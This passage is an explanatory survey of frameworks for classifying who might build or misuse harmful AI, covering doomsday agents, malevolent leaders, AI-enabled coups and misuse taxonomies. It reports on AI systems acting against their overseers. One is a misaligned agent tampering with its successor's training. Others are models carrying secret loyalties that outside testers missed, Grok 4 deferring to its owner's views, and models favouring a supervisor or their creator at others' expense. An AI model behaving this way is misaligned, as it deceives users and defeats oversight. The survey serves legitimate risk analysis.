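It also describes respected scientists who expect AI to succeed humanity and do not object. Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, has said that such a succession is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it, even though AIs could displace people from existence. A builder with this belief need not want to kill anyone, but could deliberately leave out the safeguards that keep people in control. Yampolskiy's 2021 survey of arguments for AI risk scepticism lists the view among ethical objections, under the name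 "Let the Smarter Beings Win", as a reason people give for not worrying. Nobody on the 2016 list has it as a motive.

### Who would press the button

In August 2016, Torres complained in *Agential Risks* that writers on human extinction mentioned psychopaths, terrorists and malevolent governments in passing, usually without saying what made each of them distinctive. The complaint fits Pistono and Yampolskiy's list quite well. Torres wanted to study "agential risk", the danger that comes from the agents who might use a destructive technology rather than from the technology itself. To show why agents matter, Torres compared a world that has many weapons capable of wiping out the species, but whose inhabitants almost never resort to violence, with a world that has one such weapon and warlike inhabitants. The second world is more likely to destroy itself.

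Torres wrote about existential risk, which covers extinction and stagnation. Torres used "stagnation" to mean a permanent and severe loss of quality of life that people survive, such as a return to Stone Age conditions or a worldwide dictatorship that never ends.

To find out who would cause extinction on purpose, Torres imagined a future in which everyone on Earth has access to a doomsday button. Anyone who pressed it to bring about extinction would have to be both suicidal, placing no value on their own survival, and omnicidal, wanting every other human dead. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it, and ordinary suicide bombers, who give up their lives so that their group can survive or win.

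The agents who might deliberately cause permanent stagnation are a larger and more varied group than those who might cause extinction, because someone could want to cripple civilisation permanently without wanting to die or to kill anyone.

Torres described five types of agent:

- Superintelligence, which Torres counted as an agent because a machine of human intelligence or above makes its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals.
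- Idiosyncratic actors, who act on private grievances, as many school shooters do. Torres thought this type had the most potential members.
- Ecoterrorists, some of whom might want humanity gone for the sake of the planet while others want only the end of industrial society.
- Religious terrorists, especially apocalyptic groups that see themselves as fighting the final battle of history. Torres knew of no notable group that had wanted both its own death and everybody else's.
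- Rogue states, which Torres considered a threat of stagnation and hardly ever of extinction.

The test excludes anyone who needs the world to continue, so corporations and criminals are missing. Of Pistono and Yampolskiy's eleven possible builders, only the doomsday cult passes the test, and only if its members want to die along with everyone else. The depressed person is suicidal, but nothing in the entry suggests a wish to kill humanity.

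The test is a little too strict, as one of Torres's own examples shows. Torres asked whether a violent environmentalist who wanted people to stop having children would press a button that sterilised the whole human race, and thought he probably would. The button would lead to extinction without killing anybody, so the person who pressed it could live to old age and need not be suicidal. The requirement that the person be suicidal holds for a weapon that kills everyone at once, but an AI with harmful aims might work more slowly.

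A larger limitation of Torres's test, when applied to malevolent AI, is that it assumes the button already exists. Torres set aside the skill, money and help an agent would need, to isolate what people want. FJehn argues that one should also ask who might build the button, and that institutions with large resources are much better placed to do so than isolated individuals. The people who pass Torres's test may be almost entirely different from those who could build a superintelligence.

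Torres's scheme does have one advantage over the 2016 list. If programmers deliberately gave a superintelligence hostile goals, Torres would count both the machine and the programmers as agential risks, although only the machine would directly cause the catastrophe. This matters because their goals could differ. The programmers might want a limited war but lose control of a system that pursues an unlimited one.

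In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, December 2016), Torres added negative utilitarians, who believe that morality should reduce suffering as far as possible. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this view seems to call for a "world-exploder", because people who do not exist cannot suffer. Torres also suggested matching agents to the tools that suit them. A negative utilitarian would want a weapon that was very likely to kill everyone, since a partial success would leave survivors in misery. An anarchist who wants civilisation to collapse would prefer something that damages the economy and spares the biosphere.

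The same reasoning can apply to malevolent AI. Pistono and Yampolskiy thought such a system might keep people alive to torture them. For a negative utilitarian, this would be about the worst possible result, so a hostile superintelligence that its maker could not fully control would be a bad choice of weapon. Cults that want a final war might care much less about its reliability.

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later separated agents' goals from their motives and distinguished four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Groups can share a religious motive but have different goals, or pursue the same goal for different reasons. Most of Pistono and Yampolskiy's entries combine motive and goal in a single phrase, so it is unclear whether the corporations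 on their list want money, power or the ruin of a competitor.

### Where the intent sits

Critch and Tsimerman sort omnicides by who intended them. Their categories are, in order, omnicides that nobody intended and those intended by states, institutions, individuals and AI. Since one omnicide might fit several categories, they suggest putting it in the first that fits.

Because of the order of the categories, a state's use of an AI system built to exterminate people goes under states, even if the system intends the deaths as much as its makers do. Critch and Tsimerman reserve the AI category for systems that intend to kill without any human intention to commit omnicide. Malevolent AI in the narrow sense therefore always falls under one of the human headings, which makes the responsibility clear but doesn't show what kind of machine did the killing. A government that ordered soldiers to use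 ordinary software in a massacre would appear under the same heading.

Critch and Tsimerman also have a much broader idea of intent than Torres. Their definition of intentional omnicide includes cases where someone means to kill only part of the population but ends up killing almost everyone. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a person who plans one murder and causes many deaths is guilty of mass murder. Their example for states is a war in which both sides have programmed fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. Each response sets off another until nearly everyone is dead. The leaders would never have pressed Torres's button, and some want to stop, but backing down would look weak. Critch and Tsimerman count these deaths as intentional omnicide because the leaders meant to kill somebody.

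For institutions, they imagine robotics companies at war with governments. One company releases a disease and keeps a vaccine for its own staff, hoping to bargain for their safety, and the bargaining fails. Like Pistono and Yampolskiy's corporation, the company breaks the law to get what it wants, but its motive is fear, which is not on the 2016 list.

Only the story about individuals involves people who want everyone dead, and Critch and Tsimerman give them four motives. Some want justice for unforgivable wrongs such as genocide or damage to the environment. Some want AI to make a fresh start without humanity's flaws, and others want to end human suffering. The last group enjoys power over other people and regards killing everyone as the greatest possible expression of it, so these people don't fit the division between actors who want dominance and actors who want destruction.

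The scheme covers every omnicide, because any mass killing is either intended by somebody or not. But Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate which category is most likely, and they present their stories as possibilities to avoid. They also leave out extinction through infertility, so their taxonomy has no place for the environmentalist with the sterilising button.

### Profiles from security research

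Security specialists describe a threat actor by its goals and capabilities. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) profiles four actors who might secretly tamper with the most advanced American AI systems to sabotage them or give them hidden loyalties to someone else. Its subject therefore only partly overlaps with malevolent AI.

| Actor | Motive | Skill | Resources | Access | If caught | Likelihood |
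|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Rivalry, intelligence, sabotage | Very high | Few budget limits | From outside or through recruits | Diplomatic costs, perhaps sanctions | Highest |
| Insiders | Ideology, foreign recruitment, grievance | High | Their own access and expertise | Already inside | Prosecution | Moderate |
| Misaligned AI agents | Goals that emerged in training | Depends on the model | Whatever their environment allows | Already inside | Retraining or shutdown | Low at present, may rise soon |
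| Terrorist organisations | Political aims, military advantage | Moderate | Small budgets, little expertise | Public sources | Military retaliation, prosecution | Moderate, with less chance of success than states |

Banerjee and Aarne judged nation-states the most likely actors because states have strong motives, plenty of resources and a record of sabotaging nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They gave reasons for this judgement but no numerical estimates. They worked from an American point of view, so the states they had in mind are mainly rivals of the United States. Pistono and Yampolskiy's entry for governments covers any government, including one that builds a harmful system for use on its own citizens.

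Banerjee and Aarne's profiles bring back the insider, whom Pistono and Yampolskiy had left out. They note that this category overlaps with states, because a foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee, and they give particular attention to executives, who can often override security controls. They also add an actor missing from Pistono and Yampolskiy's eleven entries: a misaligned AI that helps to develop its successor and might tamper with the training so that the successor inherits its goals.

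Banerjee and Aarne set aside cybercriminals because tampering with a model takes a lot of skill and earns little compared with ransomware or stealing data. They also concluded that the difficulties of making money by influencing financial advice outweighed the likely profit. Pistono and Yampolskiy's criminals want a system of their own that commits crimes for them and takes the blame. Banerjee and Aarne's argument doesn't count against that, since it concerns secret changes to other people's systems. An entry on a list has to specify what the actor would do, because a criminal who is unlikely to sabotage someone else's model may still be likely to use criminal software.

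### What a usable entry needs

A list of potential builders is useful if it helps someone decide whom to watch and which defences to fund. Each entry therefore needs to state the actor's goal and, separately, its motive, along with its skill, resources and access, what it has to lose, and whether it would build a new system or alter an existing one. Each entry also needs a likelihood estimate with reasons, and a date, because an actor that lacks the skill this year may get it from a better AI tool next year.

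Security practitioners already keep some of these apart. Version 2.1 of STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats, has ten terms for an attacker's motive, including dominance, ideology, notoriety, revenge and "accidental", and a separate scale of six resource levels from an individual to a government (OASIS, 2021). Several of the 2016 entries fit these motives easily, with the psychopath under "notoriety" and the risk denier under "accidental".

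A doomsday cult looks rather different under each scheme.

| Scheme | How it describes a doomsday cult |
|---|---|
| Pistono and Yampolskiy | A cult that wants to bring about the end of the world by any means |
| Torres, five agent types | A religious terrorist group, a threat of extinction if its members want to die too and otherwise of stagnation |
| Torres, four goals | Any of the four, most obviously an apocalyptic war or extinction |
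| Critch and Tsimerman | Individuals if the cult is small, an institution if it is large |
| Banerjee and Aarne | A terrorist organisation with moderate skill, a small budget and no inside access, moderately likely to try |
| STIX 2.1 | Motive: ideology. Resources: anything from a club to an organisation |

Combining the rows gives a fuller entry, but some of it is uncertain. The goal is the hardest part to establish, because a cult's talk about the end of the world is poor evidence of what it wants. FJehn cites research showing that apocalyptic language in terrorist groups rises and falls with their fortunes, and that leaders use it to recruit or keep members. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, told an interviewer that they expected to survive the apocalypse and help rebuild afterwards, so a group like Aum fails the button test.

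A cult with the skill and resources that Banerjee and Aarne attribute to terrorists could not train an advanced AI from scratch. It would have to alter a system that someone else had made, or recruit a person who already worked on one. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that terrorists are moderately likely to try, but this estimate does not directly apply to cults because it concerns politically motivated groups tampering with American models.

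Their column on consequences fits cults worst. They expect terrorists to be wary of retaliation that could destroy their organisation, which is reasonable for a group that wants to hold territory or win concessions. A cult waiting for a final war might see an American military attack as confirmation that the war had started.

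## The view that the danger lies in malevolent people who hold power

Heads of government and executives of AI companies could get hold of an advanced AI much more easily than a cult that wanted to end the world with one. Some writers therefore worry less about outsiders with terrible aims than about cruel or power-hungry people at the top of ordinary institutions. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) made the general case in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The essay focuses on human character and discusses AI as one of several technologies.

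### Dark traits and dictators

Althaus and Baumann start with Hitler, Mao and Stalin and look for what their personalities had in common. Stalin turned on former friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, had the film shown repeatedly. All three put enormous resources into personality cults.

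Psychologists call the tendencies involved dark traits. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and a craving for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness, boldness, impulsiveness and an absence of guilt. Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. People who score high on one trait tend to score high on the others, so some psychologists have proposed a single "dark factor" behind them all, comparable to general intelligence.

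Almost everyone has malevolent traits to a small degree, such as a willingness to flatter a boss or enjoyment of a rival's embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for the few who clearly have at least some of these traits to a very high degree. They define malevolence by personality, whereas a malevolent AI is defined by what its builder wants it to do. A fanatic with an unremarkable personality could therefore build a malevolent AI, and a sadist could run a company whose AI does no harm.

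Malevolent people matter to the long-term future only if they gain power, and Althaus and Baumann think they often do. Their examples include Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot, and they suggest that people with dark traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Narcissists and Machiavellians want power and fame more than most people do, and their traits may help them get it. In a country without the rule of law, reluctance to betray or murder rivals is a considerable disadvantage.

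Hitler, Mao and Stalin would probably not have pressed Torres's doomsday button, because each wanted a world to rule. People who would shape the future badly plausibly far outnumber those who would end it, and the former have repeatedly held power.

The worst case in the essay is a dictator who acquires an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that obeys him and a technology, such as mind uploading, that keeps him alive indefinitely. Nobody would be left to restrain him, and his rule could become permanent, an outcome often called lock-in. Malevolent leaders could also cause harm they did not intend. Dark traits are associated with risk-taking, so such a leader might ignore warning signs in an AI project and end up with a system that nobody controls. An accident caused by a leader's character does not fit well into Yampolskiy's grid, which separates purpose from mistake.

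Yampolskiy imagined engineers uploading the brain of someone they had not vetted. Althaus and Baumann propose screening for dark traits in the first people to be uploaded, and in the people whose judgements engineers use to train powerful AI systems.

### Measuring malevolence

Most measures of dark traits are interviews or self-report questionnaires, and a clever malevolent person can lie. Research on psychopathy also relies heavily on prisoners, so psychologists know most about the psychopaths who got caught. Althaus and Baumann fear a different type, people who control their impulses well, avoid criminal convictions and have no reason to see a therapist.

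The Psychopathy Checklist, one of the most widely used scales, is not designed to find the malevolent people this view is concerned with. Its 20 items fall into two groups. One covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann argue that someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, even though the first person's total would be lower.

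Later research supports the distinction. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes* splits psychopathy into meanness, which it counts as socially harmful in itself, and disinhibition, which it does not. If the harmful part is common to all the dark traits, a single scale for that common core might work better than a separate questionnaire for each trait. *Item Response Theory Analysis of the Dark Factor of Personality Scale* examines such a scale among Chinese college students, and gives the need for fewer questionnaires as one reason to use it. However, shortening the test does not make it harder to cheat on.

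There is also little evidence on how many dangerous people to expect. *Psychopathy by U.S. state* estimates average levels for 48 states and the District of Columbia from general personality data, and treats the number of true psychopaths as a separate question. Averages are of limited use here because the worry is about a few extreme people and whether they get promoted. *Manifestations of dark personality traits in work contexts*, which compares Spain and Chile, starts from the idea that culture may change how people express dark traits and how much others approve of them. If so, a cut-off score that works for officials in one country might be wrong for another.

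Althaus and Baumann consider some alternatives. Former colleagues could rate a candidate, but he may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but would need much more research. They compare the ideal test to the checks for a top-secret security clearance, which include interviews with former spouses, friends and neighbours. They also note that a government could use a trusted test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

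Without a test, people have to rely on their own impressions, which have been poor. Chamberlain trusted Hitler. Churchill noted Chamberlain's mistake but said he did not think he was wrong about Stalin. Truman also thought that Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann admit that politicians may say such things to keep an alliance together, so the quotations are weaker evidence of bad judgement than they seem.

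### Malevolent control over AGI

A later argument applies the essay to AGI. If people with dark traits seek power more than others do, they should also be overrepresented among those who try to control AGI, whether as politicians, laboratory staff, spies or hackers. They would also be more dangerous once they controlled it. An irresponsible leader might cause human extinction by accident, but a malevolent one might gladly accept that risk or aim for something worse.

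Such a person is also supposed to be more likely to fix his values in place permanently. A humble and altruistic leader would want later generations to be able to correct his mistakes, and an engineer who carelessly built a machine whose only goal was making paperclips would not have tried to make that goal permanent. Tyrants, however, have often wanted their values to last. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and had the names of other gods erased. After his death the old religion gradually returned and Egyptians demolished many of his monuments, but an AGI enforcing his wishes might have prevented this.

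The claim about seeking power is the better supported of the two, since an obsession with power is almost part of the definition of some dark traits. The claim about permanence is weaker because people without malice could also make a goal permanent. Akhenaten's story is about religious conviction, and a kind believer might also want the true faith to last forever. An accident could also lock in a goal as firmly as a tyrant could, since, as Dung argued about the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence that wanted paperclips would have no motive to change its goal. Malice adds the risk that the permanent goal involves cruelty, and possibly that such a goal would have terrible results even if it were installed imprecisely.

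There are several arguments against making malevolent people a special concern. Ordinary security may stop them. A malevolent person seems more likely to buy what a common thief has stolen from an AI laboratory than to break in himself, and a laboratory can keep thieves out without knowing anything about their personalities. Equally bad outcomes could also occur without malevolent people. An AI might become spiteful or unforgiving in training, because refusing to forgive is sometimes an advantage in competition. Publicity about malevolent control could inspire people to attempt it. And dark traits may be the wrong thing to look for, because in a race to build AGI, stubborn pride might be as dangerous as psychopathy.

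The argument from ordinary security is strong when applied to outsiders but much weaker when applied to a person in charge of the security. The second case has since attracted a great deal of attention.

### AI-enabled coups

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI systems to do work that would otherwise need many supporters. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and these people can refuse. If AI systems did this work and obeyed one person, far fewer people could refuse. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, refers readers to an interview with the researcher Tom Davidson about such coups.

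People who fear extreme concentrations of power have different scenarios in mind. According to *New 80k problem profile*, some expect the head of an AI laboratory to take over the world, and others expect a head of state to do so. Others think economic forces could empower a few people who weren't seeking power. That would be a structural risk, meaning harm that comes from how AI changes incentives and power between actors, and it wouldn't require anyone to have dark traits.

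*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer nonplus in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, gives a rough estimate of 23 per cent for the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a politician account for only about 8 per cent, mostly because nonplus expected governments to notice a company's growing strength and be able to step in.

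nonplus based these figures on gut estimates, partly run through a simple model, and gave them wide ranges. The figures also cover small groups of any character, so the 23 per cent includes both a new Stalin and a leader who took over because he sincerely believed that his rivals would be worse.

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) took the threat from a company more seriously. Cotra argued that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars, until every country's military depends on it completely. She considered this extremely precarious even if the systems were not misaligned, particularly if AI began to speed up its own development. In June 2026 the top companies were within a few months of one another, which limited what any of them could do alone.

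Cotra and nonplus disagree about whether a government could still stop a company at that point. It can send in the police, pass laws or take the company over, but these powers would be less effective if its police, army and civil service all ran on the company's AI.

Anyone who gives AI systems enough power to take over a country also makes it easier for those systems to keep control of it themselves, so a coup's leader might not end up in power if the systems had other aims.

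### Secret loyalties

A plotter inside an institution needs its AI systems to serve him without his colleagues finding out. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into an AI system, to serve the interests of one person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the beneficiary the principal, and gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. Secrecy prevents the public, regulators and customers from objecting, as they could if a company announced whom its model favours. If the principal means harm, a secretly loyal model is a malevolent AI in the narrow sense, even if it is pleasant to everyone else.

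*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes secret loyalties that range from crude to sophisticated. A model with the crudest kind takes one fixed action when it meets a particular signal, while a model with the most sophisticated kind looks for opportunities in every conversation and uses its own judgement about what would help its principal. Researchers have already built narrow versions into open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and testers who could only question the models from outside failed to detect them. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that existing models were not yet intelligent or independent enough for the sophisticated kind, but might be in the near future.

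One well-known case resembles a secret loyalty. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged this and said it was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* takes no position on whether anyone did it deliberately. The case shows that a widely used model can defer to one man without telling its users, but it is poor evidence that anyone planned this.

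Milder favouritism also seems to arise without anyone planning it. Finke and Casper (2026) found in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies more than other people's. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models as assistants inside an organisation, reporting to a human supervisor. The models tended to favour the supervisor's personal interests without being told to, even at the organisation's expense, and the pattern suggested that they were acting to benefit the chief executive in particular.

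These results could help a malevolent executive in two ways. He may get some loyalty from an AI system just by being its boss. If he installs more loyalty, he can say it was already there, and investigators would have to show that he put it there. *MaliciousSkillBench* reports the same difficulty in separating malicious add-ons from careless ones.

Banerjee and Aarne expect executives to be most tempted during a sudden leap in AI capability, when a chief executive might secretly use the new system to sway public opinion and policy. An executive can explain unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to catch misconduct. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents. Those are good examples of senior people hiding wrongdoing from regulators, but none involved an attempt to take political power. Junior engineers are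 also a danger, because they work directly on model training and attract less notice than a chief executive who suddenly takes an interest in it.

### What becomes of the 2016 list

Pistono and Yampolskiy listed governments and corporations as if each had a single will. In a coup or a case of secret loyalty, the builder is a person or small group inside the institution, working against many of the other people in it. The only entry on the list that fits such a person is the "villain" who wants to take over the world. That entry seems far-fetched beside the military and organised crime, but if the villain is a head of government, it is close to the main case. Cults, criminals and lone psychopaths become less important, since they would have to steal or imitate what an insider already has.

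The inclusion argument also matters less for this builder, who wants an obedient system and would welcome progress in alignment. If the law already gives him control of an obedient AI, he may not have to alter anything, because he can order it to do harm. That would be misuse of a system whose makers had behaved properly.

### Traits, ideology and institutions

This does not establish that personality is the right thing to worry about. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to wars, extremism and the other dangers they list "fairly weak". They chose their main examples because of the harm these men did, and they concede that historians and journalists probably notice cruelty more readily in leaders who caused disasters. Holding power may also have caused some of the dark traits seen in dictators.

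Ideology is the obvious rival explanation, and Althaus and Baumann accept that fascism, violent communism and fundamentalist religion have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than anyone's personality. They concentrate on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for stable government, while hardly anyone works on malevolence. This neglect suggests that useful work remains to be done, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. 80,000 Hours likewise reports that very little work exists and that it is unclear how the problem compares in size with others.

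Their better argument is that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did far less harm. This comparison holds ideology roughly constant, but institutions changed along with the leader. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office in 1964, which nobody managed with Stalin, so he may have done less harm partly because his power was more limited.

The statistical evidence is thin. Althaus and Baumann cite a study by Gallagher and Allen (2014) in which American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. Other studies they cite link dark traits to extremist views and an intention to commit political violence, but intentions and opinions are weak evidence of what a person would do in office. Althaus and Baumann also argue that because psychopathy strongly predicts homicide, it presumably plays some causal part in large atrocities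 too.

A murderer can act alone, but the atrocities of Hitler, Stalin and Mao needed huge numbers of people to carry them out, most of whom can hardly have been psychopaths. They took part because of ideology, fear and obedience. If AI systems did their work instead, a mass killing would depend on one person's decision, much as a murder does, and that person's character would matter more than it did in the twentieth century. The historical record therefore tends to understate how much personality could matter after an AI-enabled coup. This dependence on one person is also a reason to keep anyone from having sole command of such systems. That safeguard would help against a fanatic with no dark traits as well as against a sadist, and it would not require anyone to invent a personality test that works.

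## The view that the danger is misuse

Most people who want to do harm with AI don't need to build a malevolent system. A dictator may need only an obedient one, and a fraudster can use the same chatbot as everybody else. From 2018 onwards, researchers who wrote about human malice and AI asked less often who might build a harmful system and more often who might use an ordinary one to do harm.

Yampolskiy took part in this change. In February 2017 he attended a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", along with specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) set out the workshop's conclusions a year later. Yampolskiy is 25th of its 26 authors, who are listed in order of contribution. The paper cites an article on cybersecurity that he wrote for Harvard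 Business Review in 2017, but not his taxonomy or his paper with Pistono.

### Attackers with ordinary tools

Brundage and colleagues define malicious use loosely, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". They considered only cases in which a person or organisation deploys an AI system, or compromises somebody else's, to undermine another's security. They also covered only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years, which excluded superintelligence. They left out indirect harm, such as mass unemployment, and harm from rivalry between well-meaning groups, such as a race in which everyone cuts corners on safety.

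Brundage and colleagues judged whether an outcome was harmful from the victim's point of view. This avoids the disagreement Yampolskiy noticed over whether an AI that enforces a creed is malevolent, because the people living under the creed would decide. But it also makes the category very wide. On a literal reading, a country that defends itself with drones is using AI maliciously, because it means to compromise the invaders' security. They accepted that readers might draw the line elsewhere and thought most of their proposals would still apply.

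*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* divides the threats into three domains by what the attacker endangers. Digital security covers attacks on computers and on the people who use them, including impersonation with synthetic speech. Physical security covers attacks with drones and other machines, and attacks that make machines such as self-driving cars crash. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and deception. The paper presents these political threats as most worrying in authoritarian states, but says they could also damage honest public debate in democracies.

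Pistono and Yampolskiy listed types of attacker. Brundage and colleagues instead asked how AI changes the number of people who are able and willing to attack. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, so people who could not previously afford an attack may now be able to. Existing attackers can attack more often, because the system is easy to copy or run with more computing power. Cheaper attacks also make it worthwhile to target victims who were not worth the trouble before.

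Their main example is spear phishing, a fraud in which each message is tailored to its victim. Tailored messages work better than identical ones, but somebody has to research each target, so attackers have had to choose between many crude messages and a few good ones. If software did the research and the writing, they could send good messages in bulk, even in languages they do not speak.

AI might also make people more willing to attack. Someone who leaves an assassination to a machine can stay anonymous and doesn't have to see the victim. Brundage and colleagues point out that military drone operators, who still watch their targets and pull the trigger, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. Someone who left the whole killing to a machine might feel much less distress.

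Unlike a list of motives, this approach can predict that attacks will increase as tools get cheaper, even if nobody's character changes. It explains less about attackers' aims, since it treats a thief and a mass murderer as responding to the same costs.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) includes an invented scenario that comes close to Yampolskiy's concern. A cleaning robot of a common make gets into a ministry in Berlin and works alongside the ministry's own robots. When it recognises the finance minister, it approaches and kills the minister with a hidden bomb. Somebody has altered the robot to pursue a murder, which makes it a malevolent AI in the narrow sense, though a very limited one. In 2018, malicious use still included changing a system's aims.

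### Accidents, misuse and structure

A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that it had become common to divide the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. They define misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, and say the clearest cases involve malicious motives. Accident risk is the possibility of harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

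Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought these definitions useful but too narrow, because both cover only the last step before the harm: the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They also wanted to consider how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, which they called a structural perspective. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Similarly, if AI enabled a state to track and destroy its rival's nuclear missiles and submarines, the rival could feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and a nuclear war might follow without either side using an AI weapon.

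Their reasoning suggests asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. The harm was misuse if it depended on a malicious person's motives or access, and an accident if a more careful engineer would have prevented it. If the danger would have been much the same either way, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

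One event can fall into more than one category. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were trying to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit. The death was an accident, but market and career pressures made it more likely.

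Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not mention either of Yampolskiy's papers or discuss anyone who builds an AI to do harm. By their definitions, the harm such an AI did would count as misuse, because the AI would be doing what its maker intended and its maker's aim was unethical. Any damage beyond what the maker intended would be an accident.

### Classifications that kept the builder

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) returned the focus to a system's creators. They classify harm to a whole society by asking a series of questions about the people who made the technology, and the first question answered "no" determines the category.

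| Question | Category if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference |
| Were they acting mainly for a state? | Criminal weaponisation |

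If every answer is yes, the category is state weaponisation. The "flash crash" of 2010 is an example of diffused responsibility. Trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the American stock market within minutes, before people reversed the damage.

Critch and Russell cite Yampolskiy's taxonomy but not his paper with Pistono. They object that the taxonomy leaves out some cases because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. When several systems with different objectives interact, there may be no such intention. This is a fair criticism. For example, no single designer's mistake caused the flash crash, and nobody caused it on purpose.

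Critch and Russell's questions concern only a system's creators, which makes ordinary misuse awkward to classify. If a user commits a huge fraud with a well-meant chatbot, the questions apply to the company that made the chatbot, and the fraud may end up under "worse than expected". But their examples of criminal weaponisation are delivery-drone software that somebody repurposes to carry explosives and a therapy program whose goal somebody alters so that it causes psychological trauma. They seem to count a person who alters a system as one of its creators, as the definition of malevolent AI does.

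Critch and Russell describe a possible technical defence for publicly released software. Its makers could add a check that refuses dangerous requests, then scramble the combined program so that nobody could remove the check. Cryptographers had worked out some of the theory, but in 2023 the methods were far too slow to use. The defence might hinder someone altering another person's system, but somebody building his own would leave out the check. For states with strong AI research, Critch and Russell mostly suggest reducing the incentives for war, for instance with AI that helps countries to negotiate.

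*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has a category called malicious use, for cases in which individuals or groups intentionally use AI to cause harm. Its other categories are AI races, which have environmental or structural causes, organisational risks, which have accidental causes, and rogue AIs, which have internal causes. The paper cites Yampolskiy's taxonomy for this division by cause, but does not cite *Unethical Research*. Yampolskiy's "environment" covered such things as cosmic rays and signals from space, whereas the paper uses the word for competition between companies and between countries.

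Malicious use in this paper includes disasters caused by individuals or small groups, and governments and corporations using AI to entrench their power. It also includes people deliberately releasing rogue agents, as an open-source project tried to do with ChaosGPT in 2023. Unlike a hammer or a toaster, an agent can pursue a dangerous goal by itself. According to the paper, releasing a powerful agent could cause mass destruction even if nobody had told it to harm people.

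The same category includes a real example of someone reversing a system's goal, much as in Yampolskiy's story about the cancer-curing AI. In 2022 researchers changed a system for designing safe medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated designs for 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The researchers were demonstrating a danger and did no harm, but the example shows that a small change of goal can be enough to make a narrow system dangerous.

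### Misuse in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines risks from misuse as those "where actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm". Its other categories are malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI across society. The report states that the categories overlap and leave some risks out. More than 100 independent experts contributed to it, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

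The part on misuse covers criminal uses of fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The typical offender uses a general-purpose system that someone else made for ordinary purposes. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, comes under malfunctions. A system that somebody designed to escape control would fit neither category well, since it would not be malfunctioning and nobody would exactly be using it.

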